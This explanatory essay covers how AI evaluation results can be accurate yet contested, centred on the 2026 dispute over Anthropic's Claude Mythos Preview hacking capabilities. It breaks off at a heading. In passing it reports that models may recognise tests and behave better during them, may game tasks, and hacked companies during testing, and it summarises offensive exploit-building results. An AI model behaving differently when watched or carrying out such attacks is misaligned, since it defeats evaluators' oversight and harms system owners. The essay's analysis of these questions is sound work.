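# Public trust in accurate but contested AI evaluation results, and how to communicate them

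## What it means for a result to be accurate and still contested

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes researchers giving a model a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Some evaluations measure capability in a field such as hacking or biology, and others test for unwanted behaviour such as lying. Many use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. A score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which controls its tools, memory and number of attempts.

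The companies that build models (developers) test them in-house and act on the results. A developer may make a model decline certain requests from the general public if it looks very capable in biology, or postpone its release if it misbehaves. Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, test many of the same models. One of the best known is the nonprofit METR. TIME reported in March 2024 that its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing evaluations. METR first tested whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Its researchers gave each model as much help as possible, including the best prompts they could find, suitable tools and extra training, because a model that makes no progress with that help will probably make none without it.

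Governments also test AI models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute (NIST), already evaluates some of the large companies' models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. NIST also has a voluntary programme that scores models on blind data. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). Academics also build and run evaluations.

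Most results appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. NPR found that details of how the developer reached a result can be scant. Some outside evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, and several have adopted a common list of questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. Journalists then reduce all this to a paragraph or a headline, which is probably all that most people see. Much may already be missing from the material journalists start with. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives a test's precise conditions, or enough to tell whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings.

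### Measured error and validity

The rest of this section uses an invented result. A developer gives its model 200 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting failed virology experiments. The model gets 150 right, or 75 per cent, and a group of trained virologists averages 60 per cent.

JCGM's *measurement error*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. The vocabulary splits error into a systematic part and a random part, which varies unpredictably from one repeat to the next. If the developer asks the same 200 questions again, the model might get 146 right, and then 153 the next time, because its answers involve some chance. Averaging over many runs shrinks this variation. The choice of questions also adds random error. If the 200 are a random draw from a large pool, the standard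 error of the 75 per cent score is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 200, or about 3 percentage points, so a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 69 to 81 per cent.

Systematic error stays the same or varies predictably when a test is repeated. If the answer key is wrong on 8 questions that the model answers correctly, the model loses 8 marks on every run. The run that scored 150 should have scored 158, or 79 per cent, so the systematic error is minus 4 percentage points. Repeating the test will never reveal this error, so someone has to check the key. The score can then be corrected, as JCGM notes of known systematic errors in general.

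Measured error is the known or estimated distance between a test's readings and the true value. Readers often get no estimate of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Methods for this exist, and a NIST report of February 2026 demonstrates one on 22 models and three popular benchmarks.

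Validity, by contrast, is whether a test measures what people take its result to show. The virology questions are multiple choice, but someone with a failed cell culture has no list of answers to choose from. Even if the answer key had no errors, a model could score 79 per cent on every run and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while missing part of what it is meant to measure.

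An accurate benchmark score may not measure what the benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions reused from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with large numbers, where language models struggle. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, so BBQ accuracy may be measuring reasoning. Evaluators also worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, in which case a good score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves afterwards.

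To be accurate in this sense, a result need only be correct, within its stated error, about what the test measured under the stated conditions. A result is contested if a substantial audience disbelieves it or disputes its meaning. A result can be both. For example, the virology score, with its answer key corrected and an interval attached, could be accurate even if half the virologists in the country reject the conclusions the developer draws from it.

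### The number, the interpretation and the decision

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates a measurement from its interpretation and from the claims or decisions that follow. In the paper's example, a system correctly answers 15 of 20 questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Somebody concludes that it is proficient in competition algebra, and then that it reasons about mathematics at a human level. Each conclusion goes further beyond the 15 correct answers. The paper groups claims with decisions, but it helps to separate them in public disputes, because many people accept a claim about danger and object to what a company or a government does about it. A dispute can therefore be about the number, what the number is supposed to show, or what somebody does because of it.

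Suppose the developer with the virology test announces that its model scored 75 per cent and beat the specialists. The developer concludes that the model could guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. It will therefore block virology questions for ordinary users, and it wants the law to require a licence for any model this capable. A virologist reads the announcement, checks a sample of the questions, finds the marking fair and accepts the score. She rejects the interpretation, because no untrained person took part in the test and picking one of four answers is very different from growing a virus. She also rejects the decisions, because her students would lose a useful tool and small companies could not afford the licence. Running the 200 questions again would not address her objections, because she doesn't dispute the score.

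Other combinations are fairly common. A health official might doubt the interpretation just as much but still support the block as a precaution with little downside. A civil libertarian might believe the model is dangerous and still oppose licences.

People can often reasonably dispute the interpretation of an accurate result. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman say that claims about what a model can do often fail to match what the benchmark measured. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78 per cent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it should, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These percentages rest on expert judgement,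 and when two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately. The percentages also describe academic benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024, not the private tests reported in system cards, which could be better or worse. Official guidance does not always help with interpretation either. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, puts it outside the scope of its best-practice document on automated evaluations.

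The opposite mistake is to reject the score along with the inflated claim. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that olympiad scores are reasonable evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, even though they are poor evidence of human-level reasoning. The virology score likewise supports the smaller claim that the model knows a lot about why experiments fail. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test. He also said, without contradicting himself, that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

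### Trust and trustworthiness

Our virologist could at least look at the questions. Most people cannot, and would not know what to look for, so they have to take a source's word for the result. Trust is the listener's attitude to the source, while trustworthiness is a property the source has or lacks whatever the listener thinks. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has long insisted on this distinction, argues in *How to trust intelligently* (2013) that trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest. Trust can therefore be limited to some matters. A reader might trust a developer to count correct answers but not to publish the tests that went badly.

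More trust is therefore a poor goal. In a talk on rebuilding trust, O'Neill gives the example of people who trusted too much and handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," she says in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* She argues in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* that a source cannot simply obtain trust, because the other party gives or withholds it. A source can supply reasons for trust, but they will always fall short of proof, because, as she observes in a lecture hosted by the University of Cambridge, we do not need trust where we have proof.

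Brundage and colleagues apply the same standard to AI when they ask for "well-calibrated trust" in developers, and say that third parties are right to doubt companies that evaluate themselves. They recommend outside auditing, and they have a stake in it because several of them work for organisations that already assess AI models. But the standard is sound whether or not auditing is the right remedy. Suppose a company makes ten safety announcements and five of them are wrong. A slicker video that raises belief in all ten leaves its audience worse informed. A better practice would raise belief in the five accurate announcements and lower it in the others, which might well leave the company less trusted overall.

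### Who doubts, and who is listening

Safety results draw two opposed kinds of sceptic, one of which suspects that developers exaggerate the danger. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. ABC News reported that President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a columnist for Singapore's The Straits Times recalls that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous and later released it without disaster, and sees the same sales pitch in Anthropic's 2026 warnings about its Mythos model.

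Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that this suspicion is plainly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. He adds that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is decent evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it does not establish whether any particular test result is right.

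Other sceptics suspect that developers conceal danger. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said companies have repeatedly not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally. The Stop AI movement calls the companies' safety commitments empty words. Some critics hold a bit of both suspicions. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers, such as AI in weapons.

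The two camps can read one result in opposite ways. On hearing that the virology model scored 75 per cent, the first sceptic suspects the developer chose an easy test to impress investors, and the second suspects it chose a weak harness to keep the score down. If a retest gives 65, the first feels vindicated and the second suspects someone pressured the testers. A different score cannot reassure them both, so the developer would have to show how it chose the test and the harness, and what it left out. Public argument leaves little room for such detail. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complains that only two opinions are now heard: that AI may well kill everyone, and that saying so is marketing.

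Every audience includes sceptics of both kinds, but audiences want different things from a result. The public mostly needs to know whom to believe. Journalists choose whether a headline reports the number, the interpretation or the decision, which partly determines what the public argues about. Independent experts want to know the method. Experts in AI ethics and AI safety raise similar doubts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found the theme that safety claims must earn their evidential authority in about 75 per cent of the AI-ethics papers it examined and 76 per cent of the AI-safety papers.

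Officials have to act on results, sometimes under a statute. The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the classification may mean little if the benchmarks do not capture that risk. Buyers also have to act on results, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Rival firms can often judge a test as well as independent experts can, but they stand to gain or lose from the result. Other firms in the industry have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, thinks there have been too many warnings and that companies can set their own pace, according to a Vietnamese newspaper report, Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi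 ro AI*.

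## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the public. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of high-severity security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead offered the model to a group of large technology companies and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

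In security research, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working program that takes advantage of it. An AI model can often find a vulnerability without being able to build an exploit for it, and much of the argument about Mythos depends on which of these two abilities a test measured.

Anthropic claimed that the flaws were real and serious, that the model was a large advance on earlier ones, and that general release would be unsafe until better safeguards existed. Many people accepted or rejected all three claims together, but some could be true and others false. The flaws could be real even if older models could also have found them, and the model could be a large advance but still do little damage if released to the public.

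Critics began questioning the announcement within a day. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, argued that Anthropic had made the test easier than real life, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that progress was only incremental. "We were played," he wrote, "to a certain degree". The security researcher Bruce Schneier called the announcement a PR play in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), and told an interviewer in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* that Mythos might not be a step change at all. Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to *That Mythos Moment*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The writer Cal Newport drew the broadest lesson in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, advising readers to discount almost everything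 an AI company claims until somebody independent has verified it.

### Whether the flaws exist

Anthropic could publish very little of its evidence in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a handful of flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They withheld nearly everything else because software makers had yet to fix more than 99 per cent of the flaws, and publishing the details would have helped attackers.

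The figure of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports showed the same agreement, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more at the next severity level down.

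Anthropic admitted that secrecy made some of its claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, it posted cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents, for various unpublished flaws and exploits. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing discoveries afterwards, but until the document is published, no one can use the hash to check whether the flaw is real.

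Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the public had seen a highlight reel. Above all, they wanted the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, because if a model reports hundreds of real flaws among thousands of false ones, skilled people must still sort them. Carlini and colleagues had given part of an answer, but no overall rate. They concentrated on memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically, and had not yet encountered a false alarm in the video software FFmpeg.

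*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, gave a better answer. By then the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real, including 1,094 (62.4 per cent of those examined) that they also rated high or critical.

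About one in ten of the examined reports was a false alarm, and another 28 per cent described real flaws that were less serious than the model had rated them. The model's severity ratings held up less well than they had in the 198 reports. The two figures do not measure exactly the same thing, but Anthropic's April projection depended on agreement with the model's ratings staying high, and that agreement seems to have fallen. In May, Anthropic used the lower rate to project nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. This projection assumes that the unexamined reports are as good as the examined ones, so the final number will be lower if the reviewers started with the most promising reports.

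In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published on 8 June, Schneier pointed out that almost nobody had patched anything, said there was something "fishy" about the data, and objected to being asked to take the company's word. Maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, which does look odd at first. To explain the low count, Anthropic had said in May that maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days before disclosure, that some repairs go out without a public notice, and that many maintainers are so overloaded that some had asked it to slow down. These reasons are plausible, and a low repair count is stronger evidence about the supply of maintainers than about whether the flaws are real, but Schneier's request for the underlying details was still fair.

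The best evidence that the flaws were real comes from people who fixed them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities it found while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic reported both figures in its May update, and Cloudflare assessed its own results, but Mozilla had little reason to ship 271 fixes just to please Anthropic.

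Many serious flaws are therefore confirmed to exist, with more than a thousand severe ones checked individually in open-source code alone. The claim of "thousands" of severe flaws was a reasonable projection from too small a sample, and the projection became better supported in May. The public still depended largely on Anthropic's word for the claim that every major operating system and browser had serious unknown flaws.

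### The missing browser protection and the trend

Marcus's point about an easier test concerns Firefox. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in an older version of the browser, and asked it five times per group to turn them into a working exploit. The model succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72 per cent. In the earlier version of this experiment, Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

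The test ran without the browser's sandbox, which limits what code from a web page can do. A success would therefore not have been enough to take over a real user's computer. Nearly all the successes also relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the model fully succeeded in only 4.4 per cent of attempts, though it still did better than its predecessors.

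Anthropic disclosed the missing sandbox and the reliance on two bugs in the system card. Marcus was right that the 72 per cent does not measure a threat to people browsing the web, and many readers of the headlines would have thought it did. His point weakens the comparison between models less, since the older ones also worked without the sandbox and still mostly failed. Carlini and colleagues also reported a separate case in which Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that got past a browser's sandboxing.

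Newport made the fullest case that progress was in line with the earlier trend. He noted that people had worried about language models and hacking for years, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 unknown flaws. On CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. He called this solid incremental progress.

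It is fair to describe the CyberGym score as part of a steady trend, although the gain of 16 or 17 points came near the top of the scale and roughly halved the failures, from 33 per cent of tasks for Opus 4.6 to 17 per cent for Mythos Preview. The number of Firefox exploits, however, rose from two to 181, which is nothing like a steady trend. Whether the model seems a step or a leap therefore depends largely on the measure chosen. CyberGym is the less relevant one here, because Anthropic was claiming that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later explained that Anthropic's greatest concern had been the model's ability to assemble complete attacks.

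Anthropic also estimated the trend in its models' capabilities from hundreds of benchmarks in many subjects, most of them internal. It found that capabilities were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend line. In the system card, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as above the earlier trend, but with quite large error bars because few benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely. The estimate is therefore open to dispute, and it is weak evidence about hacking because it measures general ability.

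### What the small models did

The objection that cheap models could do the same thing came mostly from a single experiment. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security firm AISLE, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, inexpensive models that anyone could use. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). The results were much less consistent on the OpenBSD flaw. One model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, another recovered part of it, and one classified the code as robust.

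Schneier and Newport both cited the result. Newport counted it twice, listing a statement by the head of the AI company Hugging Face and Fort's experiment as separate confirmations, until a reader commented on the article that the statement was quoting Fort's experiment. *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, went further and said that AISLE's research "demolishes" the idea that only the most advanced models pose the problem.

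Fort had claimed less. He cautioned that the models received the vulnerable function directly, often with hints about what to consider, so their performance was an upper bound on what they would do in a search without help. He had not let them run any code or build exploits. He also wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree", and that he objected to how exclusive Anthropic had made this capability sound. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared searching without help to finding a needle in a haystack, and assessing a function already supplied to telling a needle from a single straw.

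Fort added a further problem to his article two days after the announcement, when a reader raised it. He gave the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, so the correct answer was that the code was safe. The six models that he tested three times each still reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both versions.

A model that reports a flaw in any code it is shown has not really found anything. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model that wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound functions will report about 6,700, including the one with the real flaw. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on freshly repaired functions, which look a lot like broken ones, but even a rate of a few per cent would produce hundreds of false alarms for every real flaw found.

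Fort replies that a good system around the model narrows the search and discards false alarms, so the system matters rather than the model. This has some merit. Anthropic's set-up had the model rank the files in each program by how likely they were to contain flaws, started each copy on a different file, and ran a final check on the reports, so Mythos Preview did not examine whole operating systems at once. But it did the ranking and checking itself, on a prompt that amounted to asking it to find a vulnerability, and then tested its suspicions by running the program. By contrast, Fort's models started with the results of a search that someone else had already completed.

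*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission), describes an attempt to make the comparison fairer. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning products, gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, tools and the specific files that contained the two flaws, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep narrowed the task to the function itself. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models and a fuller system, but did not claim in its write-up to have rediscovered the harder OpenBSD flaw.

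AISLE also sells a system for finding and repairing flaws that works with any company's models, so it benefits commercially if the surrounding system matters more than the model. This doesn't make the experiment wrong, and Fort published the full transcripts, which Anthropic could not do for most of the flaws it had found. But several critics who had dismissed Anthropic's findings as marketing relied on a competitor's blog post and repeated its claims without its caveats.

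### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* about a week after the announcement. AISI has run hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models using its own tests.

Part of the evaluation used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time. These exercises test skills one at a time, but real attacks combine many steps. AISI had therefore built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to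 finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI cautioned that the test network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and that the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial plant, where it got stuck on the sections involving ordinary office computers. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but that it was not yet known whether it could attack well-defended ones.

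Readers interpreted AISI's results in ways that suited them. Stephenson Harwood wrote that the institute had confirmed some of the substance behind Anthropic's claims and had debunked the extreme fears. Resilient Cyber treated the results as evidence of a serious capability. The news site Help Net Security, in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not tested any hardened networks, so the article presented an open question as a reassuring finding. The Decoder, another news site, reported the results and then asked whether Mythos was really too dangerous to release.

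The 73 per cent figure and the lack of defenders were both in AISI's report, so a reader could quote either accurately. But some people used one or the other to settle claims that AISI had not examined. The tests showed a clear advance in carrying out multi-step attacks, but they did not cover the thousands of flaws Anthropic had reported and could not show what would happen if the public had the model.

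In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, though both rates have wide margins of error because there were so few attempts. Anthropic noted in its May update that the model had by then also completed the industrial simulation it had failed in April, so the earlier failure had not shown a lasting limit.

### What later tests added

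Other testers had better measures of what Anthropic claimed was new. The essay on whether Mythos is overstated reports on ExploitBench, which measures how far models can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. Mythos Preview reached the most severe level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, depending on the run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, reached it on one or two. Anthropic had supported the benchmark's development, which is a reason for some caution. The security company XBOW ran a separate test and called Mythos Preview a major advance in finding possible vulnerabilities, especially when it had access to a program's source code.

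The same essay found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on broader hacking tests, such as breaking into networks and solving puzzles, and cost much less. XBOW also acknowledged that GPT-5.5 was the better choice for most purposes. A company choosing a tool could reasonably ignore Mythos Preview even if Anthropic's announcement were entirely true.

The most awkward result for Anthropic came from curl, a data transfer program that runs on a very large number of devices. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, expected a Mythos scan to find many flaws, but it found one, of low severity. Earlier AI tools had found a dozen or more, though he conceded that those may have been easier to find. He concluded that the launch had been an amazingly successful marketing stunt. Fort later wrote, in the comments on another copy of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, that AISLE's system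 found six more confirmed flaws in curl after the Mythos scan.

Curl is small in scope and among the most thoroughly audited programs, so a short list of flaws is partly to Stenberg's credit. The six flaws that AISLE found afterwards are harder to explain. On at least one target, a well-built system using other models beat Mythos Preview. Fort had argued this all along, and the result supports him better than his original experiment did. However, Mozilla's 271 repairs to a far larger and more complicated program count in Mythos Preview's favor.

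The evidence supports the claim of a large advance in building exploits and in sustained attacks on weakly defended networks. The claim is probably also true for finding flaws, but that is less certain, and the lead depends heavily on the program and on the system around the model. Anthropic's critics were right that Mythos was not uniquely capable at hacking in general. Schneier himself had granted in April that the new models wrote effective exploits without human involvement and could find more complex flaws. By June he was writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. The evidence does not support a denial that strong, and as one of his readers pointed out, he could hardly be sure of it while complaining that Anthropic had not released the data.

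### Whether release would have been unsafe

Critics of Anthropic immediately compared the model to GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive text, so it released progressively larger versions between February and November of that year. GPT-2 now looks weak, so the comparison makes any later claim that a model is dangerous sound slightly ridiculous.

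OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is relevant to how much weight a developer's fears deserve, because OpenAI, like Anthropic in 2026, was predicting how other people would use its model. The episode doesn't help establish whether a flaw in OpenBSD is real or whether a model can complete a 32-step attack, and OpenAI had much less evidence of that kind. The uneventful outcome of the nine-month staged release doesn't prove that immediate release would have been safe. But a developer can credit its own caution whenever nothing happens, so a harmless outcome can never prove its fears wrong. People who noticed this in 2019 had some reason to be unimpressed by similar warnings in 2026.

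Anthropic's case rested partly on the model's ability to help untrained people build exploits. Carlini and colleagues reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a complete, working exploit. If that is typical, general release would give attack skills to many people who now lack them. Anthropic added in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that cyberattacks could become much more frequent if companies released such models without safeguards against misuse. On the other side, AISI could confirm only that the model could attack weak networks, and GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking in general, was already on the market. But GPT-5.5 was far worse at building exploits, the ability that worried Anthropic most.

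Officials responded within days, while the argument was still going on. According to Stephenson Harwood, British financial authorities held urgent discussions, and the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned the heads of major banks. The officials evidently thought the risk serious enough to meet about, but they were reacting to the same announcement as everyone else.

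Several critics agreed with more of the warning than their headlines suggested. Schneier thought the people who were panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could say when it would arrive, and he and Lie wrote that holding the model back was evidence of seriousness. They objected to a private company deciding alone whose software to defend first, and asked for independent audits and compulsory disclosure of overall performance figures. Marcus denied that the threat was immediate but said the demonstration proved that regulation and technical defences had to be put in order. A perfect test score would not resolve these disagreements, which are about timing and who should decide. Anthropic's decision was also a matter of judgement, since its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model, according to a footnote in the system card.

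It is still unclear whether general release in April would have been unsafe, because it didn't happen and later events don't settle the question. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic widened access to its advanced cyber capabilities, including a successor called Mythos 5.1, through three tiers of permission, but only for security professionals who qualify. Their conduct will reveal little about what everyone else would have done with Mythos Preview.

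## How the source's interests change what a result proves

Many people who dismissed the Mythos announcement argued more from Anthropic's motives than from its evidence. That can be reasonable, because a report is evidence for a claim only if the source would have been less likely to make the report if the claim were false. Someone who thinks a company would make a claim whether or not it was true learns nothing from hearing the company make it, even if the company is right.

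### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

P stands for probability. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 20/80, or 0.25. The prior odds are the listener's odds before hearing the report, and the posterior odds are those afterwards.

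Suppose a developer reports that its new model can break into company networks without help. Two listeners thought this 20 per cent likely beforehand, and both expect the developer to report such an ability 90 per cent of the time when it is real. The trusting listener thinks the developer would make the same report only 10 per cent of the time if the ability were not real. She multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises them from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69 per cent. The suspicious listener thinks the developer would make the report 60 per cent of the time if the ability were not real. He multiplies his odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and ends up at 27 per cent.

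Counting cases gives the same answers. Out of 100 claims like this one, 20 are true and the developer reports 18 of them. The trusting listener expects the developer to report 8 of the 80 false claims too, so 18 of the 26 reports would be true. The suspicious listener expects it to report 48 of them, so only 18 of the 66 reports would be true.

If he put the chance of a false report at 90 per cent, he would stay at 20 per cent even if the report was correct. Repeating the announcement wouldn't help, because he thinks the developer would repeat a false one too.

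A developer can publish a false report without lying. It might have made a mistake, picked an easy test, published the best of several runs, or overstated the result in the headline. A listener can therefore put the chance of a false report at 60 per cent without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

Bayes' rule does not determine which listener is right about the developer. The 60 per cent is a belief, and he could check it against how the developer's earlier claims turned out. If he made it up, he is reasoning correctly from a bad guess. A complete cynic, who thinks a company would warn of danger whether or not the danger existed, cannot later take the company's silence as a sign of safety, because on his view silence is as uninformative as a warning.

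### Warnings and reassurances

A warning that a model is dangerous can also be an advertisement for it. A model that can defeat a bank's defences is probably also very good at ordinary programming, which customers pay for. Uljan Sharka, the head of the European AI company Domyn, goes further in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026). He says that the technology has reached a plateau, that the companies train the frightening behaviour into their models, and that talk of doom props up their valuations before they sell shares to the public. He adds that a safety delay gives them time to build something that matches the hype.

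Sharka also has a commercial interest in the dispute. As VandeHei points out, his company, Domyn, competes with the American companies to sell AI systems, so he would have reason to call their fears exaggerated whether or not they were. He bases his view on years of building such systems, but OpenAI and Anthropic say their fears come from private tests and from models he has never seen. A careful reader should therefore give his accusation only a little weight, and he thinks the companies' warnings deserve little weight because of their own interests.

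The advertising theory also explains warnings about a model's great ability much better than warnings that a model ignores its instructions, since hardly any business wants to buy a model that does that. Sharka accounts for the second kind by saying that the companies stage the misbehaviour, but that is a much stronger accusation than exaggeration, and he would need evidence of staging to support it. Warnings can also bring regulation, restrictions on sales and awkward questions from customers. Anyone estimating how often a company would issue a false warning has to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of publicity.

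A company's obvious motive for publishing a reassuring result is to protect a launch. Suppose a listener thinks it 60 per cent likely that a new model is safe enough to release. She expects a company with a launch date to publish a reassuring report 95 per cent of the time if the model is safe, and 80 per cent of the time if it is not. After reading the report, she is 64 per cent sure the model is safe, so she has learned almost nothing. If she expected the company to reassure the public about an unsafe model only 20 per cent of the time, she would be 88 per cent sure after reading the same report.

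A reassuring report can also be accurate but misleading. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the tests companies publish before a release may not have represented where the model was actually used. Anthropic acknowledged that when its models hacked three companies during testing, they were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. An accurate good score for the public version would have revealed little about that risk.

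A company may want its model to sound powerful and also want it to sound under control, even in the same week. Suspicious readers are right to notice this, but they need to ask of each report which result would have served the company's interest. A theory that explains every possible report by self-interest gives no reason to expect one report rather than another.

### Findings against the reporter's interest

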